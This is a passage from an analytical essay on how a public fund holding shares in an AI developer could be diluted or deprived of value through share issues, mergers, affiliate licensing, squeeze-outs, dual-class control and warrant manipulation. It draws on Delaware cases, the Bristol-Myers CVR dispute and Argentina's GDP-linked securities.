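| Free top-up | 10%, $125 billion | 10%, $112.5 billion | 10%, $100 billion |

The free top-up exactly offsets the dilution from shares given to insiders, but when investors pay for their shares, it makes the public richer at other shareholders' expense. If an investor pays $250 billion for 250 shares, those shares are worth only $244.6 billion once the public receives its free ones. Investors who foresee this will offer less, so the other existing shareholders bear the cost. In effect, the public takes 10 cents of every dollar the company raises.

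This can stop worthwhile projects. If a $250 billion investment adds $270 billion to the company's value, the shareholders other than the public pay the full $250 billion but get only 90% of the gain, or $243 billion, so they would turn it down. The investment has to add about $278 billion for them to break even. The burden grows quickly with the size of the public's stake. The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would maintain a 50% stake through a matching-issue rule, giving the public one free share for every share that anyone else receives.

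A limit on the top-up makes its cost predictable. If the top-up covers only the first $500 billion of new money, the public gains at most $50 billion from issues at full price, and later investors know they won't be diluted. The right could instead end on a fixed date, such as ten years after the public receives its shares. But a developer that wants to squeeze out the public can wait for the limit to pass and then issue shares to its allies.

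A more precise limit would give the public only enough free shares to replace the value it has lost. In the example, that means none after an issue at full price, 12.2 after one at half price and 27.8 after a gift. This limit again requires an independent valuation. A cruder rule could end the top-up for shares sold to outside investors for cash but keep it permanently for shares issued to directors, staff and large existing shareholders. A company that has become economically dominant and no longer needs outside money loses little by discouraging investors. There is therefore a case for limiting the top-up while the developer is still raising capital and removing the limit later.

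Even an unlimited top-up is partly a promise, because the company has to issue the extra shares. The charter should reserve enough authorised shares for the top-up, or the board may need a shareholder vote to issue them.

### The right to refuse

The public could also ask for a protective provision, a charter term that forbids a specific action unless a particular class of shareholders consents. The company could put the public's shares in a separate class, as OpenAI did with its nonprofit's Class N shares, and the charter could require that class's approval before the company issues more than a set number of shares.

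The public could then stop a harmful share issue without cash or a valuation. If the charter requires a larger vote than the law does, Delaware law lets shareholders remove that requirement only by the same larger vote. But the public could also block an issue the company badly needs, or demand payment for its consent. Investors will be wary of giving anyone that power, and a Delaware case from 2002 shows how they can get around it.

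### How a merger got around two vetoes

The venture capital firm Benchmark was the first outside investor in Juniper Financial, a credit card company. Benchmark and other early investors held preferred shares, which became junior when the Canadian bank CIBC bought preferred shares that ranked ahead of them. CIBC invested $145 million, held most of the votes and could choose six of the eleven directors.

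The charter required Juniper to get the junior holders' consent before it could make a materially harmful change to their rights, or authorise or issue shares that ranked ahead of theirs. In 2002 Juniper was running short of capital, and only CIBC would provide the $50 million it needed, in return for a new senior class of shares. The junior holders had pre-emptive rights but didn't put up more money.

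Juniper first considered amending its charter, then realised that the junior holders could block this. Instead it created a subsidiary and planned to merge it into Juniper. Juniper would survive with the same business, but the merger would replace its charter and exchange the junior shares for new ones with weaker rights. If the company closed, the old shares entitled their holders to about $115 million ahead of ordinary shareholders, while the new ones entitled them to $15 million. Once CIBC had bought its new shares, the junior holders' stake would fall from about 29% to 7%.

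Benchmark asked Delaware's Court of Chancery to stop the deal, but Noble (2002), in *Benchmark Capital Partners IV, L.P. v. Vague*, refused the day before the merger was due. The judge held that the special rights of preferred shareholders must be clearly expressed, and neither veto mentioned mergers. Four years earlier, Delaware's Supreme Court had told drafters they could cover mergers by adding the words "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise", but Juniper's charter did not include them.

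Benchmark came closer to winning on the issuing of the new senior shares. The merger would authorise the shares, but Juniper would issue them afterwards, and the replacement charter still required the junior holders' consent to issue them. Noble found that this veto plainly applied, but CIBC, the buyer of the new shares, could waive it. CIBC could not waive it for any act that would "diminish or alter" the junior holders' "financial or economic rights", but Noble found this exception too ambiguous to help Benchmark.

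The judge was deciding only whether to halt the deal before a full trial, and Benchmark didn't rely on its claim that the directors had acted disloyally. The judge also gave weight to the risk that Juniper would collapse without the money and leave the junior holders with almost nothing, an argument a rich developer couldn't make. But the ruling on the charter's wording didn't depend on Juniper's finances, so a public fund could lose its veto in the same way if its charter protections didn't mention mergers.

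The fund could also ask for a "no impairment" clause, a general ban on getting around the charter's specific terms. The NVCA's model charter omits one, partly because unhappy minority investors could use it to sue. A public fund would want the clause for that reason, although Delaware courts interpret such clauses narrowly.

### Who gives consent?

CIBC could waive the junior holders' veto because the charter gave that power to a larger group in which CIBC held a majority of the votes. Saverin had given his votes to the person who later diluted him. In both cases, requiring shareholder consent gave little protection because the party seeking consent could also provide it.

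A public fund can lose its independence more gradually. If the company appoints or pays the fund's trustees, they may consent to whatever the board proposes. If the board can issue more shares in the public's class, it can give 101 to an ally, who will then outvote the public's 100. To prevent this, the charter would have to fix the size of the class, restrict who may own its shares and bar the company from choosing the fund's managers.

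### A new class that ranks ahead

A company can also reduce what ordinary shareholders will receive without issuing more ordinary shares. Suppose the developer in the example sells an ally a new class of preferred shares for $100 billion, with a right to the first $400 billion if the company is sold. If someone then buys the company for its new value of $1,100 billion, the ally receives $400 billion and the ordinary shareholders divide the remaining $700 billion. The public gets $70 billion, although it still holds 10% of the ordinary shares. A top-up right that counts only ordinary shares would give the public no additional shares to make up for the loss.

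Delaware law offers little protection by default. It gives a class of shares its own vote on charter amendments that adversely alter the class's rights, but courts have treated the creation of a senior class as burdening older shares without altering their rights. If the charter already authorises "blank cheque" preferred shares, the directors can set the terms of a new class without any shareholder vote. The NVCA considers such authorisation unusual in companies backed by venture capital. To close the gap, the public's veto would have to cover both authorising and issuing senior shares, and expressly include those created through a merger.

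## How can a stake lose value while its percentage stays the same?

A public fund can hold 10% of an AI developer for decades and still receive very little. Its percentage fixes its part of whatever money reaches shareholders, but other people decide how much that is. Without issuing new shares to dilute the fund, they can keep profits inside the company, move profitable work to another company, force the fund to sell, or let someone else be paid first.

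### Keeping the profits

The best-known case about withheld dividends is the Michigan Supreme Court's *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919). In 1916 Henry Ford, who owned 58% of the Ford Motor Company, stopped its special dividends even though the company had about $52.6 million in cash. Roe (2021) describes the company as a highly profitable monopoly that needed cash for its enormous River Rouge factory. Ford also testified that he wanted cheaper cars and more jobs, and that shareholders had made enough. He was sued by John and Horace Dodge, who owned 10% of the company and had begun making their own cars.

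According to a federal court's later account in *Kales v. Woodworth* (1927), the trial judge ordered the directors to pay out half of the company's cash surplus. The Michigan Supreme Court upheld that order. The company owed $19.3 million after deducting the special dividends it had paid since the lawsuit began, and of this the Dodges received $1.9 million and Henry Ford about $11 million. But the Michigan Supreme Court lifted a ban on the factory, because judges "are not business experts", so Ford remained free to reinvest future profits.

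Kawaguchi notes that lawyers widely cite the Ford case for the principle that a company exists "primarily for the profit of stockholders". That principle rarely forces a company to pay a dividend today, because under the business judgment rule courts defer to directors who inform themselves and have no personal conflict of interest. To overcome that deference, the legal scholar Weiss writes in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026), a Delaware shareholder has to show bad faith or a decision so irrational that it wastes the company's assets. In 1968 an Illinois court let the Chicago Cubs refuse to install floodlights, even though the club's president allegedly objected only because he thought baseball belonged in the daytime. Henry Ford lost partly because he was so frank about his motives, whereas a well-advised board would say it was investing for growth.

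An AI developer could easily defend that answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had $131 billion on hand in October 2026. Its stock market listing in November raised about $117 billion more, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. But Mowshowitz also counts roughly $800 billion in commitments to pay for computing power, and writes that there will be no dividends. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against other people's interests and a stated public purpose, which gives them another lawful reason not to pay dividends.

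Reinvestment helps the fund as long as the company earns more on the money than the fund could. But suppose the company reinvests $1 billion of the fund's part of the profit at 4% a year, while the fund could earn 8% elsewhere. After 30 years, the fund has $3.2 billion instead of $10.1 billion, and a court is unlikely to intervene.

### Moving value to another company

Suppose a developer licenses its models to an affiliate that the same founders control and in which the public owns nothing. An independent customer would pay $50 billion a year, but the affiliate pays $10 billion. The developer loses $40 billion a year in profit, and a fund with a 10% stake bears $4 billion of that. If investors value the company at ten times its profit, the fund's shares lose $40 billion in value.

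The founders lose money on their own shares in the developer too. If they own 30% of it, they lose $12 billion a year there, but if they own all of the affiliate, they gain $40 billion through it. If insiders own a fraction c of the developer and a fraction a of the affiliate, a licence underpriced by U gives them a net gain of:

(a − c) × U

In this case that is 0.7 × $40 billion, or $28 billion a year. They gain whenever they own a larger share of the affiliate than of the developer.

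The same arithmetic applies to suppliers that own shares. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers to help finance it, and Zinner reports that it bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares at the listing. That is less than 0.1% of the company. If Broadcom overcharged Anthropic by a dollar, it would lose less than a tenth of a cent as a shareholder. Its shares therefore give it almost no reason to avoid overcharging, though there is no sign that it does overcharge.

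Insiders can also move chips or staff. In 2024 Elon Musk had Nvidia redirect thousands of AI chips from Tesla, a listed company, to X and xAI, which he controlled privately. Musk said that Tesla had nowhere to install them. The same year, Amazon, Google and Microsoft made deals with the startups Adept, Character.AI and Inflection. Weiss describes these as deals in which the larger company hired the startup's employees and licensed its technology instead of buying the startup. The licence fees went towards paying back the startups' investors. A public fund with 10% of such a startup would still own 10% after the deal, but of a company without its engineers, plus its share of whatever fee the board had accepted.

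Courts examine such deals more closely than dividends. In *Sinclair Oil v. Levien* (1971), Sinclair owned 97% of a subsidiary and had drained it with huge dividends. Delaware's Supreme Court allowed the dividends because the other shareholders received their proportionate share. But the subsidiary had also sold oil to another Sinclair company, which paid late and bought less than it had agreed to. The other shareholders gained nothing from those breaches, so Sinclair had to prove that its conduct was fair, and it failed.

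A public fund could rely on the same rule, although Delaware narrowed it in 2025. The fund would first have to learn about the licence, then argue about the fair price of a model with no close substitute. The claim would normally belong to the developer, so any damages would go to the developer and its existing board. Delaware requires a shareholder vote only when a company disposes of all or substantially all of its assets, and a licence can fall well short of that.

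### Forcing the public to sell

A merger known as a squeeze-out can turn the fund's shares into cash without the fund's agreement. The founders set up a new company, and its board and the developer's board agree to merge the two companies. If holders of a majority of the votes approve, the fund receives cash for its shares, which are cancelled, while the founders keep shares in the surviving company. A parent company that owns 90% of the developer can do this without a vote.

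A shareholder who objects to a merger can ask for appraisal, in which a Delaware judge determines the fair value of the shares and the company pays that amount with interest. The fair value excludes any gain from the merger. The shareholder must demand appraisal before the vote and must not vote for the merger.

The computer maker Dell shows how this can go wrong. Its founder, Michael Dell, and an investment firm took the company private in 2013 at $13.75 a share. In 2016 a judge valued the shares at $17.62, but Delaware's Supreme Court overturned that ruling because the judge had given too little weight to market evidence, including the deal price. The investment manager T. Rowe Price opposed the buyout, but its voting system mistakenly recorded votes in favour, so the firm lost its right to appraisal and paid its clients $194 million in compensation.

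Relying on market prices is a serious weakness when insiders know more than investors. Suppose the market values a developer at $1,000 billion, but its founders know it has a 30% chance of a breakthrough that would make it worth $20,000 billion, and is otherwise worth $1,000 billion. Ignoring delay, its expected value is $6,700 billion, so a 10% stake is worth $670 billion. A judge who trusts the market will award $100 billion. Even if the judge awarded $670 billion, the public would have no stake if the breakthrough came, when that stake would have been worth $2,000 billion. If the breakthrough also replaced many people's jobs, the public would need the money most at that point.

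Appraisal isn't guaranteed either. In 2021 Delaware's Supreme Court held that sophisticated investors can waive the right to it in advance, so a fund should check its shareholder agreement for such a waiver.

Citizens who own shares individually can lose them more simply. Suppose 100 million people own one share each, and the company exchanges every 1,000 old shares for one new one. Each person would be due a thousandth of a share, but Delaware law lets the company pay them cash instead. The exchange normally needs a shareholder vote but carries no right to appraisal. A single fund with the same 100 million shares would get 100,000 new ones and keep its stake.

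### Putting other claims first

A charter amendment can reclassify the fund's shares and change their rights. A class vote on such changes does little to protect a fund that holds the same class as everyone else, because the other holders can easily outvote it. A charter can also treat owners of identical shares differently. In 1977 Delaware's Supreme Court upheld a railway company's charter that gave large shareholders fewer votes per share than small ones.

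Lenders and landlords are paid before shareholders. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, report that Anthropic has $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Leases like these don't reduce the value of a stake if the company gets its money's worth. But suppose a founder's investment firm lends a developer $500 billion at 12% when a bank would charge 7%. The developer pays an extra $25 billion a year, and the fund bears $2.5 billion of it. If the loan is secured on the developer's models, the firm can also seize them if the developer defaults.

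The founder is on both sides of this loan, so a court would again ask whether it was fair. If the lender is independent, the business judgment rule protects the directors even when the deal turns out badly.

### What votes add

A non-voting share can carry the same right to dividends as a voting one, but its owner has little say over any of these decisions. Ordinary votes help a 10% shareholder mainly when the others disagree. The fund's 10% would decide the outcome if founders and other investors were on opposite sides with 45% of the votes each, but it couldn't change the outcome if the founders had 50.1%. A charter can also allow cumulative voting, which lets shareholders put all their votes behind one candidate. A 10% shareholder could then elect one of ten directors, who could at least find out about an underpriced licence.

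Many technology companies use dual-class shares, which give founders far more votes than their financial stake alone would. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
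| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes, the same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the only share | Elects a majority of the board | No |

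Public investors "will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter", according to the filing quoted in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). New share issues can't dilute the founders' vote. If most of the founders can't agree, their share of the vote follows the split among Class A voters. That share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in their company for 90 days.

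Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million Class N shares, roughly 5% of the company. They were worth about $70 billion at the offer price of $83. The fund has no ordinary votes, but its shares become voting shares if it sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would not reduce their control. Each owns about 240 million shares, and the pledge would cut their combined stake from roughly 10% of the company to about 2%. Together they would then bear only 2 cents of every dollar that Anthropic lost by underpricing a licence. People who give away most of their fortunes may not be tempted by such a deal, but their remaining shares would give them little financial reason to avoid it.

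### The case for founder or trust control

Ordinary investors might use their votes to demand faster profits. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, acknowledges that Anthropic's structure could protect long-term research from this pressure, but objects that it gives a small group a great deal of authority. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. If they also have none in its affiliates, they gain nothing from moving value out of the company.

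Outside shareholders have also done well under founder control. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies that listed with dual-class shares since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The gap may arise because the most promising founders find it easiest to insist on extra votes. Three years is also too short to show what happens once a company no longer needs investors.

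Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and complains that it seems designed for good governance, not AI safety. Good governance may be more useful to a public fund worried about underpriced licences. But protecting a company's mission doesn't necessarily protect its shareholders, because a board committed to benefiting humanity might decide, as Henry Ford did, that the money would do more good elsewhere.

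### When formal control fails

Weiss argues that formal control often matters less than control over the money, computing power or talent that an AI startup needs. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman to lead a new team, almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and investors considered writing off their holdings. Five days after the dismissal, the board reinstated Altman, and three of the four directors behind the dismissal lost their seats.

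Even selfless directors may have to give in to an investor's threat. In one of Weiss's examples, a product would do society 5 units of good as it is, or 15 with an added safety feature. An investor threatens to let the company close unless it releases the product immediately. Releasing it does 5 units of good and closing does none, so the directors release it without the feature. A public fund with a veto over licences would face the same problem if the company asking for a cheap licence also supplied the developer's chips.

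Weiss is also sceptical of profit caps. OpenAI once limited its first outside investors to 100 times their money, with any excess going to its nonprofit. But a cap limits only what investors earn from their shares, while large technology companies often invest to get early access to a startup's technology or to gain a customer for their cloud services. Weiss cites a survey of 79 corporate venture funds in which only 11% put financial returns above such aims.

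Under the licence formula, a cap on an investor's returns could make matters worse. An investor that has reached its cap loses nothing when the developer's profit falls slightly, so c is effectively zero. It then gains a × U from an underpriced licence to its affiliate, which is more than it would gain without a cap. If every investor has reached its cap, the nonprofit bears the whole loss.

Weiss's argument about control is strongest while a developer needs other people. An economically dominant developer no longer needs them, so whoever had the votes would face fewer limits than OpenAI's board did in 2023. Weiss accepts that formal control works better when a startup relies less on outside money, computing power or its founders' knowledge, and that two companies are too few to generalise from. In 2025 OpenAI abandoned a plan to end its nonprofit's control, after public criticism and while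 a lawsuit was pending, which suggests that formal control has some value.

### Terms that protect the value of a stake

A public fund can negotiate a charter term against each of these threats.

| Threat | Term | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld profits | A mandatory distribution of, say, a fifth of spare cash every year | The company draws up the accounts, and the law limits dividends when it has no surplus or recent profit |
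| Transfers to an affiliate | A look-through right to the same percentage of any affiliate that receives the developer's models, chips, staff or contracts | Insiders may use a company that appears independent |
| Large asset sales and licences | A consent right, so that they need the fund's approval | Someone has to notice the deal, and a supplier may put pressure on the fund |
| Squeeze-outs | A right to take shares in the surviving company instead of cash | The wording must cover every kind of merger and share exchange |
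| Senior claims and reclassification | A separate class for the fund, with a veto over insider loans and changes to its rights | Debt on fair terms can still build up ahead of the fund |

A mandatory distribution can start too early. If a developer earns 30% a year on reinvested profit and the fund could earn 8% elsewhere, $1 billion grows to $3.7 billion over five years if it stays in the company, compared with $1.5 billion if the fund receives it and invests it elsewhere. The fund would do better if payments began on a later date, or once the developer's cash exceeded a set level.

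A look-through right removes the need to value the licence, which is the hardest part of the licence example. If the fund owns 10% of both companies, an equal gain through the affiliate offsets the $4 billion a year it loses through the developer. The fund still depends on the affiliate's board to pay dividends, so the affiliate's charter needs the same protections.

Weiss notes that startups have long used their charters to give investors vetoes over matters such as dividends, and that a recent Delaware amendment also lets companies grant vetoes by contract. A contract is riskier for the fund because directors may argue that their duty to other shareholders requires them to break it and pay damages.

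Neither the charter nor a contract with the company stops a founder from leaving to start a rival. After losing to the Dodges in court in 1919, Henry Ford said he would build a cheaper car through a new company. Within months he had bought out the minority shareholders, and the Dodges received $25 million for their 10%. To guard against this, the founders would have to sign the look-through right personally and extend it to companies they start later.

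## What do warrants and other contingent securities add, and how do they fail?

A developer that refuses to hand over a tenth of its shares today may still agree now to hand over shares later if it becomes enormously successful. It could make that commitment by issuing a warrant or another contingent security. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation has a warrant from OpenAI, and the US government has one from the chipmaker Intel.

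### Why pay only on great success?

Suppose a developer's shares trade at $10. Investors see a 90% chance that each share will be worth $5 in five years and a 10% chance that it will be worth $55, which averages $10. A warrant to buy one share at $10 will be worth nothing in the first case and $45 in the second, or $4.50 on average. Ignoring interest and dilution, 100 warrants therefore cost existing shareholders as much as 45 shares.

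| Gift to the public | Average value | Value if shares fall to $5 | Value if shares rise to $55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 shares | $450 | $225 | $2,475 |
| 100 warrants | $450 | $0 | $4,500 |

If AI threatens wages mainly when its developers succeed, the public may prefer warrants, because they pay most when people most need the money. Existing shareholders may prefer warrants too, because they give up nothing if the company does badly.

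Directors also run less legal risk. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that American courts judge a company's spending by what it seemed to cost at the time, not by how it turned out. Facebook's 2005 options for Mark Zuckerberg look very generous in hindsight but were ordinary pay for the head of a small company. The same rule should apply to a gift of warrants.

The public gets no votes or dividends until it turns its warrants into shares. Warrants can also become more valuable when the developer takes more risk, even if the average value of its shares stays the same. If the developer swapped its 10% chance of $55 for a 5% chance of $105, its shares would still average $10, but the average value of a warrant would rise from $4.50 to $4.75. A public fund that held only warrants would therefore have a financial reason to welcome gambles, which is a problem if they involve the safety of AI systems.

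### The equity version of the Windfall Clause

O'Keefe and colleagues suggested paying the public in stock options or contingent convertible bonds so that investors would be less inclined to favour rivals that hadn't signed the Windfall Clause. Banks already issue such bonds, which convert into shares when the bank is in trouble, but the windfall version would convert when the company does extraordinarily well.

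Changing the form of payment doesn't remove the cost. A company that owes $1 billion in cash can raise it by selling new shares, and a company that owes $1 billion in shares can issue them and buy back the same amount. Investors end up in much the same position either way, because their concern is how much of the future profit goes to someone else.

The company could instead apply the clause only to profits attributable to the shares that existed when it signed. This would reassure later investors but make the clause easy to escape. If a startup signs with 1,000 shares and then issues 4,000 more to investors and staff, only a fifth of its profit falls under the clause, and the top rate of 50% becomes 10% of total profit. The company can then sell more shares and use the money to buy back the original 1,000, after which the clause covers no profit at all.

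A fixed number of warrants is easier for investors to accept because they know the most shares the public can get. Without a top-up right, 100 warrants for one share each can never give the public more than 100 shares, so later share issues dilute its claim. The company could instead issue, on the day it signs, a class of shares that ranks behind all others and receives money only above a very high level of profit. Those shares would be worth little at first, and the company wouldn't need to issue anything later.

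The bond converts when the company's accounts show a windfall, whereas a warrant becomes valuable when the share price rises, which can happen years earlier, as soon as investors expect the windfall. The company draws up its own accounts, but it can't set its share price while many outsiders trade the shares.

### What a warrant yields

The fixed price in a warrant is its strike price, K. The simplest way to use a warrant is to pay K and receive a share. But a public fund may have no cash, so many warrants allow settlement in shares without payment. If the share price is S, each warrant is worth S − K, and N warrants are worth N(S − K). The company delivers that value in shares, each worth S, so the holder gets:

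N(S − K) / S = N(1 − K/S)

With 100 warrants and a strike price of $10, the results are:

| Share price | Shares received | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $10 or less | 0 | $0 |
| $12 | 16.7 | $200 |
| $20 | 50 | $1,000 |
| $100 | 90 | $9,000 |

Between the second row and the last, the share price rises about eightfold and the value of the warrants rises 45-fold. Once the share price is far above the strike price, a warrant is worth almost as much as a share. For example, Zuckerberg's Facebook options had a strike price of 6 cents, and the shares were worth $34.03 each when he exercised 60 million options in 2012. He paid $3.6 million and received 60 million shares. If he had settled without payment, he would have received 59.9 million.

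### How a dividend can wipe out a warrant

Shortly before the 100 warrants expire, the shares trade at $12 and the warrants are worth $200. The board then pays a special dividend of $6 a share, and the share price falls to $6. Shareholders lose nothing, because for each $12 share they now have $6 in cash and a share worth $6. The warrant holder gets no dividend and would still have to pay $10 for a $6 share, so the warrants expire worthless.

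The usual remedy is a term that lowers the strike price by the amount of the dividend, here from $10 to $4. The holder then receives 100 × (1 − 4/6) = 33.3 shares, worth $6 each, which restores the $200. A term that halved the strike price in line with the share price would restore only $100, unless it also doubled the number of warrants.

A very profitable developer could pay a dividend larger than the strike price. Suppose warrants on 100 shares are worth $9,000 when the shares trade at $100. If a $50 dividend lowers the share price to $50, then even with the strike price cut to zero, the holder gets only $5,000 of shares. The warrants therefore also need a term that provides the missing $4,000, either in cash or as 80 extra shares.

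Contracts often make no adjustment for ordinary dividends. A sample share contract in *Optional Adjustments Sample Clauses*, from the legal terms database Law Insider, adjusts for extraordinary cash dividends but not ordinary ones. Unless the contract defines "extraordinary" by size, a board could avoid an adjustment by paying the same $6 as four quarterly dividends of $1.50. Modest dividends also add up over the life of a long warrant. If a company pays out 3% of its share price every year for 20 years, its final share price will be about 46% lower than if it had kept the money and earned the same return on it. Shareholders receive the dividends to make up for this, but warrant holders don't.

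### Other ways to lose a warrant

The table shows what else could go wrong with the same 100 warrants and which terms would help.

| Event | Effect on the holder | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The shares trade at $9 on the last day and $100 a year later, and the holder gets nothing | A very long life, and automatic settlement if the shares are above $10 on the last day |
| Share split | The company turns each $20 share into two $10 shares, and the warrants fall from $1,000 to nothing | Twice as many warrants at half the strike price |
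| Merger | A buyer pays $9 in cash for every share, ending the warrants years early | New warrants on the buyer's shares, or extra shares for the lost time |
| Delisting | The shares no longer trade, and the board values them at $12 when they are worth $100, so the holder gets 16.7 shares instead of 90 | An independent valuation, or a right to pay $10 a share and take all 100 |
| Refusal | The company delivers nothing | Shares that a third party already holds, or a lawsuit |

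Ordinary business contracts contain protections against a merger. A term in Law Insider's *amounts of options clause* turns old options into options on the surviving company and requires that company to reserve enough shares for them. But a public fund whose warrants became warrants on a private company owned by the founders might struggle to sell its new shares or learn what they were worth. Some convertible bonds instead give holders additional shares if they convert in connection with a takeover, as in the sample in Law Insider's *monthly conversion report*.

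After a delisting, the right to pay cash is useful because a holder who pays $1,000 and takes all 100 shares doesn't need anyone to agree on the share price. The fund would have to find the $1,000, but a strike price of one cent would cut this to $1.

If the company refuses to deliver the shares, the holder is left with a contract claim, as under a profit pledge. But as Bridge noted, a court may be more willing to order delivery of shares that the holder can't buy elsewhere.

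These are all failures of delivery or adjustment. When a security's payout depends on a stated event, the party that owes the money may be able to influence whether that event happens.

### Bristol-Myers Squibb and the missed deadline

In 2019 the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb bought its competitor Celgene for $80.3 billion. Celgene's shareholders received one Bristol-Myers share, $50 in cash and one contingent value right (CVR) for each of their shares, according to the federal appeals court decision in *UMB Bank v. Bristol-Myers* (2d Cir. 2026). Buyers use CVRs when they can't agree with sellers on the value of an unproven product. The buyer pays less at first and promises to pay more if the product succeeds.

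Each CVR would pay $9 if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved three Celgene drugs, each by its own deadline, and nothing if any drug missed its deadline. More than $6 billion was at stake. Bristol-Myers had to use "Diligent Efforts" to win the approvals in time.

The first approval came in time. The FDA approved the second drug, the cancer treatment Breyanzi, on 5 February 2021, after its deadline of 31 December 2020. Bristol-Myers announced that the agreement had ended and that the company owed nothing.

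UMB Bank, the trustee for the CVR holders, sued in June 2021. It alleges that Bristol-Myers deliberately slowed the process and then wrongly took the CVRs off the New York Stock Exchange (Stempel, 2025, *Bristol Myers must face $6.7 billion lawsuit over delayed cancer drug*). Judge Jesse Furman dismissed the case in September 2024 because of a flaw in UMB's appointment as trustee. UMB filed a second suit that November, and in December 2025 Furman allowed some of its claims to proceed, including breach of contract. He left a jury to decide whether the delisting was in bad faith. In August 2026 the Second Circuit revived the first suit as well. Almost six years after the deadline, no court has decided whether Bristol-Myers made diligent efforts.

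Bristol-Myers had some influence over a trigger that seemed objective. The FDA, a government agency, decided on each approval, and nobody disputes the dates. But the company was responsible for seeking the approvals, so it could affect how soon the FDA was able to decide.

The all-or-nothing payment also made a short delay valuable to Bristol-Myers. If Breyanzi earned $1 billion a year in profit, a five-week delay would cost the company about $96 million and save it the $6.4 billion that UMB first claimed. A better contract would have given the company less reason to delay, though having a reason isn't evidence that it delayed on purpose. If the payment had instead shrunk by 1% for each week of delay, five weeks would have saved the company $320 million, still more than the $96 million cost. In this example, delay would cost more than it saved only if the reduction were less than 0.3% a week.

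A duty to make an effort can sometimes protect people who are owed contingent payments. Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay the former shareholders of Auris, a maker of surgical robots, up to $2.35 billion if Auris's products reached certain milestones. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the FDA then announced that such robots would no longer qualify for the easier approval route named in the contract. Johnson & Johnson wrote the payments down to zero and paid nothing. A Delaware trial court found that it had broken its promise to make commercially reasonable efforts and had acted intentionally to avoid paying. Claimants in such cases have to prove what the company could have done and why it didn't.

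A developer with warrants about to expire would be similarly tempted to hold back a product or an announcement for a few months. Outsiders would find it hard to tell this from ordinary caution, and the developer might even have a good safety reason to wait.

### Argentina's change of base year

In its debt restructurings of 2005 and 2010, Argentina gave creditors only 25% to 35% of what it originally owed them. It also gave them securities that would pay extra in years when its economy did well. Sullivan & Cromwell, the law firm that defended Argentina in the United States, notes that one condition for payment was economic growth of at least 3%. Growth also had to beat the securities' benchmark for that year.

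Statisticians remove the effect of inflation from growth figures by valuing every year's output at the prices of one base year, and the choice of base year can change the growth rate. Suppose a country produces 100 tonnes of grain and 100 phones one year, and 100 tonnes of grain and 110 phones the next. If a tonne of grain and a phone each cost $1 in the base year, output rises from $200 to $210, or 5%. If a tonne of grain cost $3 and a phone $1, output rises from $400 to $410, or 2.5%. A security that required 3% growth would pay in the first case but not in the second.

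Argentina's securities measured growth in 1993 prices. In March 2014 the government stopped publishing those figures and moved to 2004 prices. It then concluded from the new figures that it owed nothing for 2013. The securities included a provision for adjusting the benchmark after a change of base year, but the two sides disagreed about how it worked.

Four hedge funds sued Argentina in London over the euro-denominated securities. 39 Essex Chambers' *Commercial Court rules in favour of holders of GDP-linked securities* (2023) reports that in April 2023 the High Court ordered Argentina to pay €1.33 billion plus interest. The Court of Appeal upheld the order in June 2024. According to Brick Court Chambers, the funds also argued that Argentina produced some of its March 2014 figures in bad faith to avoid paying. But the Buenos Aires Herald's *GDP coupon case* reports that both courts decided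 the case on the wording of the securities, not on bad faith. Because the funds could win without proving a motive, a detailed adjustment rule is more useful than a general duty to behave well.

The English courts interpreted the adjustment rule, whereas the American rulings decided only who could sue. The contract's no-action clause generally bars individual holders from suing. The hedge fund Aurelius sued in 2019 over the payment for 2013, and other funds followed. A federal court dismissed their cases because of the clause, and the Second Circuit agreed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hedge Funds Lose Appeal Over Argentine GDP-Linked Securities* (2025). In September 2025 a judge removed the funds from another suit, over at least $5 billion, but let the trustee, Bank of New York Mellon, continue it.

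Argentina controlled its own statistical office and laws, but not the court in London. The claimants who won there still had to collect the money. In June 2026, Maza reported that the London judgment was final and that Argentina faced further claims (*Tras cerrar el capítulo holdouts, el Gobierno queda frente a frente*, 2026). The following month, the analyst Sebastián Maril said that the government still had to find the money and would probably borrow it (*Sebastián Maril*, Noticias y Protagonistas, 2026).

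### Who may sue?

The Celgene agreement also relied on a trustee, and replacing that trustee caused years of trouble. In December 2020 one of the largest CVR owners warned that the original trustee, Equiniti, had ties to Bristol-Myers. The owners of a majority of the CVRs signed a document to replace Equiniti with UMB. But under the agreement only registered holders could replace the trustee, and the registered holder of nearly all the CVRs was Cede & Co., which holds securities on behalf of investors across the American market.

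Bristol-Myers accepted the new trustee at first and challenged the appointment in court only about two and a half years after UMB sued. Furman agreed with Bristol-Myers and dismissed the case. Almost two years later, the Second Circuit undid the dismissal, holding that Bristol-Myers couldn't challenge an appointment it had accepted. Meanwhile, a former Celgene shareholder who sued separately lost because he had no right to enforce the agreement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bristol-Myers Shuts Down Lawsuit Over Celgene Investor Rights* (2026).

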